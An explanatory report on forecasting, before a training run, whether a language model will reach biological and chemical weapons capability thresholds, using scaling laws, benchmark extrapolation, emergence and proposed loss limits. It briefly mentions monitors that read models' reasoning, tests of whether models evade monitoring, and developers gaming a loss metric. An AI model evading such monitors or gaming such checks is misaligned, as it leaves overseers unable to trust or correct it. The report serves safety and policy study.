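# Forecasting biological and chemical weapons capability of a model before it is trained

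## What a forecast made before training has to predict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, summarise research papers and help plan experiments. These abilities could also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. AI companies therefore test their strongest models for weapons-relevant ability, but they can test a model only once it exists. A forecast made before training has to predict, from the plans for a training run, how much the resulting model would help a person make such a weapon. If the forecast were trustworthy, a developer could use it to strengthen security in advance, change the plan or decide not to start, and a government could forbid the run. Deciding not to start a run, or forbidding it, because of what the model is likely to be able to do is a prospective halt.

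### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of making a model. The developer runs the model on trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that came next.

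Developers track progress by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. At one tenth, the loss would be 2.30. Lower is better, and no model gets to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

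Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common approximation for pre-training is six operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The budget largely determines this number, since it limits how many chips the developer can run and for how long.

A model that has only been pre-trained can continue text but does little else reliably. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks by itself. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, describes pre-training on web pages, other datasets and text generated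 by other models, followed by post-training to produce an assistant with the values the company wants. Fable and Mythos have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

A forecast of capability has to predict what someone could get out of the model's weights, even if the public product would refuse to provide it. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, which lowers its test scores, so Anthropic ran some of its weapons-related tests on a "helpful-only" version without them. That version is closer than the public product to what a thief or a determined user could get out of the weights.

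Most testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark often used in this field, has 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratory work. Expert virologists average about 22% on it. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompting, tools or further training to bring out its best performance.

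### What a developer knows before the run

Before a large training run starts, its developer knows the compute budget, the intended size of the model and most of the planned data. The developer usually has losses and scores from a series of smaller runs done the same way. It also has benchmark results for its own earlier models and its competitors' models.

A developer knows much less about what will happen to the model after pre-training. Post-training methods change quickly, and a team may settle its recipe only once it has the pre-trained model to experiment on. Tools arrive later still. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces; by February 2026, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts, they could browse the web, run code and take long series of actions without supervision. Someone forecasting in 2023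 could have predicted the compute of every later model exactly and still missed most of these changes. A forecast may also miss abilities because of emergence, in which an ability appears in larger models although the scores of smaller ones gave no sign of it. It will miss some others because nobody has written a test for them.

### The thresholds

Uplift, the quantity that ultimately matters, is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, usually compared with people who have only the internet. If 10 in 100 people complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 25 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. The two measures can give very different impressions when the starting rate is tiny, as it presumably is for weapons.

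AI companies have turned this idea into capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that require stronger safeguards. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It includes two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy existing kinds of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model reaches CB-2 if such a team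 could use it to take a new agent, at least as harmful as COVID-19, from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline rose with each release, every new model would look like a small step.

OpenAI also has two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as something that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according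 to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, still has separate sets of biological evaluations for High and Critical.

Both companies thus distinguish, roughly, between a novice who wants to reproduce a known agent and an expert who wants to create a new one. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* makes the same distinction between people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors. The two cases call for different forecasts. A novice lacks practical skill, so the forecast has to predict whether a model can explain a procedure and troubleshoot it when it fails. An expert already has that skill, so the forecast has to predict whether a model can supply ideas and judgement that few people have. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 largely because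 the model produced few good new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had already blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

The leading companies' strongest models have, for practical purposes, already passed the novice threshold. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, and OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to the company assessment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A forecast for the next frontier training run is therefore mostly about whether the model will reach the second threshold. The novice threshold still matters for developers further behind, especially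 those who intend to publish their weights.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has expressed its thresholds as a number, which makes it hard to predict when a model will cross one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, and a training run could easily produce a model that falls between them. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees with the decision to keep Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 but asks what higher score would have changed it. A forecaster has to supply the missing definition, such as a given rise in the share of novices who complete a defined set of laboratory tasks.

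Both frameworks cover chemical as well as biological weapons, but most of the evidence concerns biology. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had done no dedicated red-teaming (adversarial testing by people) of Claude Opus 5 for chemical weapons, and all five of its automated tests concerned biology. In the "Biological and Chemical Capabilities" chapter of OpenAI's November system card, the headings for both threshold evaluations mention only biology. Few chemists take part in the testing. Of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a score of zero. Almost any forecast for chemical weapons will therefore have to use biological data and assume, without proof, that the two abilities rise together.

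### Why ask before training

Most current practice is to train the model, test it and then decide what to do. There is a real argument for this approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse in biology and cybersecurity is relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw the model and small misuse will probably be discovered before large misuse is.

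The argument is weaker once the weights can leave those servers. Anyone who copies the weights file can run the model indefinitely and train the refusals out of it, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them. Anthropic lists weight theft as a route to harm at both of its thresholds. For CB-2, it recommends that the industry reach roughly "SL4", the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. No company can build that level of security in the week between a worrying test result and a release. If the weights of a CB-2 model need such protection, they need it from the day they exist, so someone has to predict in advance that the model will reach CB-2.

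OpenAI's Critical level leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. Its safeguards apply during development, so a developer that discovers the capability only by testing the finished model has already broken its own rule for part of the development period. Something similar happened in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after evaluations over "the past few days", it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Later that month, OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, according to the Free Press Journal. A developer can evidently stop a run before it begins, but in this case the evidence came from a model it had already built.

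Testing takes time as well. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It spent those eighteen days on benchmarks and checks of safeguards. Trials that measure uplift take longer because researchers must recruit people and watch them work, sometimes for months. Companies do not run these trials for every model. Anthropic omitted them and its other resource-intensive human testing for Opus 5, reasoning that Mythos 5 was already the stronger model in this domain.

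A middle course is to test snapshots of the model during training. Anthropic does this and looks at the trend in the results. Snapshots give better evidence than any extrapolation from smaller models, but someone can steal their weights, and an early snapshot has not had the post-training that may matter most.

Even testing at intervals involves some forecasting, because the developer must judge how much the model's capabilities could grow before the next test. The first version of Anthropic's policy used a rule of thumb, a sixfold margin of scaling between the model under test and the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The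 company dropped the fixed number but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Predicting the capabilities that a whole new training run will produce will be no easier than predicting them across a sixfold increase in scaling.

### From compute to a decision

A forecast has to start from the plan for a training run and lead to a decision about that run. No single formula does this, so forecasters usually work in four steps. First, they predict the model's loss from its training compute, size and data, using a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to smaller runs. This is the most exact step. Second, they predict test scores from loss or compute, using another fitted formula called a downstream scaling law. Third, they infer uplift from the scores, with the help of trials in which people attempt tasks with and without a model. Finally, they compare the uplift with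 a threshold and weigh the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

Each link adds error of its own and passes on the error from the links before it. Let a be the number of test points that the model gains per unit fall in loss, and b the uplift per test point. If the errors are independent and the relationships roughly straight over the range in question, the variance of the predicted uplift is

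σ²(uplift) = b² × [a² × σ²(loss) + σ²(score)] + σ²(trials)

Here σ(score) is the scatter of actual scores around the fitted curve, and σ(trials) is the scatter of actual uplift around the uplift predicted from the scores.

As an invented example, suppose the loss forecast has a standard error of 0.01, which becomes 5 test points on the steep part of the curve. Scores also vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the combined standard error is about 9.4 points. If each test point corresponds to half a percentage point of uplift, and uplift varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the final standard error is about 11 percentage points. If the central forecast is 15 percentage points, the threshold is 20, and the errors are normally distributed, the model has about a 33% chance of crossing the threshold.

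If the loss forecast were perfect, the chance would be 32%. Halving the scatter in the last term instead would bring it down to 23%. With numbers like these, a more precise loss forecast helps very little if the step from scores to people remains imprecise.

The assumption that the errors are independent is also optimistic. A better post-training recipe than the forecaster expected would raise test scores, and would probably also raise uplift beyond what the scores imply. If all the errors in the example were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be 16.5 points instead of 11.

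Once the model exists, testers can measure the scores directly, which removes the first two links but not the third. Even after Mythos 5.1 had been trained and experts had red-teamed it, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. A forecast made before training has that same uncertainty, plus the errors from the first two links.

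## How well training compute predicts loss

The first step of the forecast is from compute to loss. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, and a simple scaling law describes the fall:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss on a fixed body of text that the developer kept out of training, and C is the compute spent on pre-training. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. The other term, a × C^(−b), is the reducible loss. The value of a gives its size when C is 1, and the exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and b in the earlier formula for the variance of uplift.)

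Suppose a run has a loss of 2.3, of which 1.7 is irreducible and 0.6 is reducible, and b is 0.05. If that run's compute counts as one unit, a is 0.6. Ten times the compute reduces the reducible loss to 0.6 × 10^(−0.05), or about 0.53, and the total loss to about 2.23. A hundred times the compute reduces the total loss to about 2.18. Each tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute.

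### Fitting the curve to small runs

To fit the formula, a developer first settles on a recipe. This covers the architecture (the internal design of the network), the mix of data, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the rules for adjusting training settings as models grow. The developer then trains a series of small models with that recipe, each with several times the compute of the one before, and measures their losses on the same held-out text. Software searches for the values of E, a and b that bring the curve closest to the measurements. For any given E this is easy, because

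log(L − E) = log a − b × log C

which is a straight line. A careful developer also leaves the largest of the small runs out of the fit and checks whether the curve predicts it.

In principle, three runs are enough to fit the curve. In the example, the losses at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute are 2.3000, 2.2348 and 2.1766. The second drop is 0.891 times the first, and since 10^(−0.05) is 0.891, the exponent b is 0.05. If the third measurement were 0.001 too high, the same arithmetic would give an exponent of 0.058 and an irreducible loss of 1.77, but the forecast for a run with 10,000 units would rise only from 2.079 to 2.084. A developer can therefore be quite wrong about where the curve levels off and still predict the next model's loss well. In practice, developers use more than three runs, which averages out some of the noise.

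OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known public test of the method. The company fitted this same formula to models that were trained in the same way as GPT-4 but used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured loss on text from its own codebase, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the value the formula predicted. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started but used no results from the run, so it could have made the same prediction before the run began.

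OpenAI also tried to predict a practical skill, writing short computer programs. It used HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems, and models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was similar:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, and α and k are fitted constants. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty, based on how the smaller models had done. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, since nobody can fit a curve to a pass rate of zero. It would be of little use for tasks that no small model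 can do, and many of the tasks that matter for weapons may be of this kind.

### What breaks the fit

A fitted curve holds only for the training recipe that produced it. If the developer runs out of good text and starts repeating it, the loss will fall more slowly than the curve fitted to small runs predicts. A different mix of data can raise or lower the loss on the test text, and a new architecture can shift the whole curve or change its slope.

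Forecasts of loss from compute can be wrong if the training runs behind them were poorly tuned. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. They advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the steps by which weights are adjusted as training goes on. The earlier team had used the same schedule regardless of how much text a model would see. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It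 outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights and had used about the same compute. A forecast extrapolated from Gopher's recipe would have overestimated Chinchilla's loss and therefore underestimated its capability.

Better training recipes always lower the loss relative to the forecast, which pushes the forecast towards underestimating the model. For dangerous abilities, underestimating is the worse error. In the worked example, a recipe that tripled the effectiveness of compute would lower the loss by about 0.03, half as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. The developer can allow for this by repeating the small runs with the new recipe, but a government that knows only the compute budget can't.

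The recipes have improved a great deal. McCandlish, now at Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Some models used far fewer. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss strong models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. Total compute can also mislead because it includes reinforcement learning. If a developer doubles its compute budget and spends the whole increase on reinforcement learning, the predicted loss does not change.

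### OpenAI's loss figures

Leading developers rarely publish their models' losses. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the losses of OpenAI's models in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an unreleased model from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

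Pachocki reports loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. The table gives the levels Pachocki highlights, with perplexities that assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities that OpenAI connects with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
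| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Several recent models | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | Not named | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not named | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Loss fell by only 0.23 between the original ChatGPT and a model that solves open problems in mathematics. An error of 0.01 in a loss forecast is therefore not trivial, though it is small compared with the loss gaps between most of these capability levels.

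Pachocki, who as OpenAI's chief scientist has access to all its training records, stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would emerge at these levels of loss. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could have forecast the loss of 0.76 accurately without having any reason to expect the mathematical ability that came with it.

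The essay doesn't mention any biological or chemical ability at any level. OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains, and that code is far removed from biology. Pachocki concedes in a footnote that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of their training data. The same objection applies to virology, since a developer could remove virology papers from the training data and barely change the model's loss on code.

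It is also unclear how much of the progress in abilities came from lower loss. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but points out that nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, so one would expect a correlation with loss anyway. He also notes that the loss hardly moved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. A forecast that extended the flat trend into 2026 would have been badly wrong. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

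The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published series may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

Finally, OpenAI does not know the irreducible loss of its test text. If it were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the reducible loss, but if it were 0.3, the same fall would have removed only a third. Pachocki expects that as models approach the irreducible loss, their loss will appear to improve more slowly, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability. This would make weapons capability harder to forecast, because the same error in predicted loss would lead to larger and larger errors in predicted capability.

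### A limit based on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He is worried mainly about AI taking over research on pre-training itself, which he thinks could, as soon as 2027, bring many advances too quickly for work on monitoring to keep up. The proposal is not aimed at weapons. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that it includes no first limit and no date.

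A limit on loss could allow developers to halt a run before it starts, based on the most reliable step in the forecast, the prediction of loss from compute. Suppose that developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.70, and that the scaling law predicted 0.71 for a planned run, with a standard error of 0.01. The run would have about a 16% chance of crossing the limit. If the developer went ahead, it could update its forecast by measuring loss throughout training, and could stop the run at 0.70. Developers cannot track uplift in this way. However, the limit would be somewhat arbitrary, since no one can say which abilities a model would gain just beyond it. A developer would be halting because the model was likely to be more capable in general, without any specific evidence about biology.

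A common limit also requires losses to be comparable between laboratories. At present they aren't, because loss is averaged per token and each developer decides how to split text into tokens. For example, two models might predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62. The second model would appear to have gone well past Pachocki's 0.68, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

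This is roughly the position of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the day of the proposal, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers would not be hard. They are right about the arithmetic. The usual remedy is to report bits per byte:

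bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example come out at 0.29.

Some texts are harder to predict than others, and no formula can correct for this, so laboratories would have to measure their models on the same text. Microsoft has done this with OpenAI's permission, running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set. The model's log-perplexity was 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the results are directly comparable. Few other pairs of companies could do this today, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the text secret, or developers could train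 on it.

Developers normally try to get the loss as low as they can, but a company close to a limit would benefit from a higher loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that occur. An auditor would notice that trick immediately. Subtler changes, such as an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token, would be harder to judge, and a company might have honest reasons for making them. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could easily sabotage its own score, but thinks that most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

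Larsen and colleagues support the limit on balance. Besides gaming, they worry that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. Someone could steal these algorithms in the meantime, and a company could use all of them at once as soon as the limit was lifted or broken. Old scaling curves would then be obsolete for forecasting weapons capability, because the first run after the limit would use a recipe quite different from the last run before it. The developer would have to fit a new curve from scratch.

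### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but objected to using it as a limit. He also warned against comparing the heights of the two companies' curves, because each company uses its own data and units, although the shapes can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

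Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The later o3 has a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

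Loss may still be relevant despite these figures. GPT-4.5, which had no long training in reasoning, beat GPT-4o by 10 points, as one would expect from a lower loss. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model combines a sharp fall in loss with a marked jump in capability over Fable 5.2, as 机器之心 reports. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no change in loss.

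The other two objections are about how companies would respond. Kaplan thinks they could worsen the reported loss at almost no cost without making the model weaker. He also expects a limit on pre-training alone to push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, and the figures for GPT-4o and o1 are based on OpenAI's own loss measurements.

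Kaplan would track loss, a general capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the laboratories. Most of these measures require a finished model, so no one could use them to stop a run before it began. However, Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself.

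Kaplan thinks loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A developer needs the upper bound to decide whether a planned model can safely go without CB-2 safeguards. A low predicted loss would be a reason for concern. Reinforcement learning could still add a great deal of capability to a model with a high predicted loss, so a high prediction would not be enough to justify going without them.

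## Whether loss predicts performance on particular tasks

A developer that can forecast a model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do at that loss. Performance averaged over many tasks improves fairly steadily as loss falls, but accuracy on a single task may stay at the level of guessing through several large increases in compute and then rise steeply. If weapons-relevant skills develop this way, developers will get no warning from tests on small models. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether these jumps are real, and some have looked for ways to predict them.

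### Abrupt gains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples of emergence, in which models did no better than guessing up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a steep rise in one family of models, whose accuracy at three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. A straight line through the first two results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have predicted roughly 30% for the largest model.

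Different abilities appeared at very different scales. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 models began to add three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² operations. Models needed 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations to do clearly better than chance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including virology. They needed 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

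The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the last of these tests. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded on the test without any such change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have had a plausible technical reason to doubt that more compute would be enough.

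### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Accuracy counts a long answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, its chance of getting them all right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, the improvement looked gradual. With larger test sets, they also found that small models that had seemed to have no ability got some answers right.

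The same thing happens with any procedure in several steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing the procedure is

P = pⁿ

For ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% hardly changes the final score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25 points. A small test can hide the early progress completely. At 60% per step, a tester who ran the procedure 50 times would have a 74% chance of never seeing the whole procedure succeed, and at 70% the chance would still be 24%.

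Many laboratory procedures work like this, because one contaminated sample or wrong quantity can ruin everything that follows. A developer that scored only completed procedures might see a 3% success rate and conclude that the model was nearly useless, even though a gain of 20 percentage points on each step would raise that rate to 35%. Scoring each step separately shows the trend much earlier.

The forecast is still imprecise. If the developer predicts 90% accuracy per step but the true figure could be 3 percentage points higher or lower, the chance of completing a ten-step procedure could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. The average over steps can also mislead. A model that is 99% reliable on nine steps and 10% reliable on the tenth averages 90%, but it completes the procedure only 9% of the time. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the hardest step, which in a laboratory may be the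 one that takes practical skill.

People can notice a mistake and try again. If someone gets each step of a ten-step task right 70% of the time, being able to repeat each failed step once raises accuracy per step to 91% and the chance of completing all ten steps from 3% to 39%. A model that helps its user recognise failed steps could therefore add a great deal of uplift without becoming more accurate itself. A test that requires every step to be right on the first attempt would not measure this uplift.

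A smoother score helps the forecaster, but the danger may still appear suddenly. The chance of completing the whole procedure is still what matters, because nobody can use a partly finished weapon.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered it, and found six tasks on which the probability small models assigned to the right answer rose steadily with scale while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and partial credit makes no sense. They also couldn't use the smooth curves to predict the scale at which accuracy would jump.

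Berti and colleagues also object to the replacement metric, token edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one token off by this metric, but its answer is wrong by 7,000. A similar mistake in a quantity could ruin an experiment, so a metric that scores it as nearly right may show smooth progress in something of little use.

Jumps also appear under smooth metrics. In 2024 work reviewed by Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. They scored MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark by the probability the model gave to the right answer. Performance rose above chance only after the loss fell below a certain value, and models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss. This is good evidence that loss is the right variable to forecast from, but they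 could locate the critical loss only because some of their models had already passed it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models, cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. The choice of metric cannot explain this limit. Developers choose the number of layers before training, so they could predict with certainty that a model with too few would fail the task. Nobody has worked out such a minimum for troubleshooting a virology experiment.

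If the scoring rule causes the jump, a developer can predict it by scoring small models with a measure that improves more smoothly, provided the developer thinks of the right measure before the training run. Rescoring small models will not help if the larger model really does acquire the ability suddenly.

### Averages and single tasks

The best results in predicting scores from loss concern averages. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion weights and fitted this downstream scaling law:

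average error = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

Average error is the share of answers the model gets wrong, averaged over the tasks. L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At a very high loss the last term is close to zero, so the error is about ε. As the loss falls, the error falls faster and faster. A mistake of 0.01 in the loss forecast therefore throws off the predicted test score by more points for a strong model than for a weak one.

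They combined this formula with a scaling law for loss to predict the average error of a model with 6.9 billion weights on 17 tasks. Using smaller runs with a twentieth of the model's compute, they came within 1 percentage point of the actual error. They had predicted the same model's loss from runs with only a three-hundredth of its compute, so predicting error as well took about 15 times as much compute in the small runs.

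An average score is easier to predict than the score on a single task. If scores on each task scatter around the curve by 8 points and the errors are independent, the average over 17 tasks scatters by only about 2. The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million weights beat chance by 10 points, which removed the tasks that such small models couldn't yet do. They acknowledge that individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

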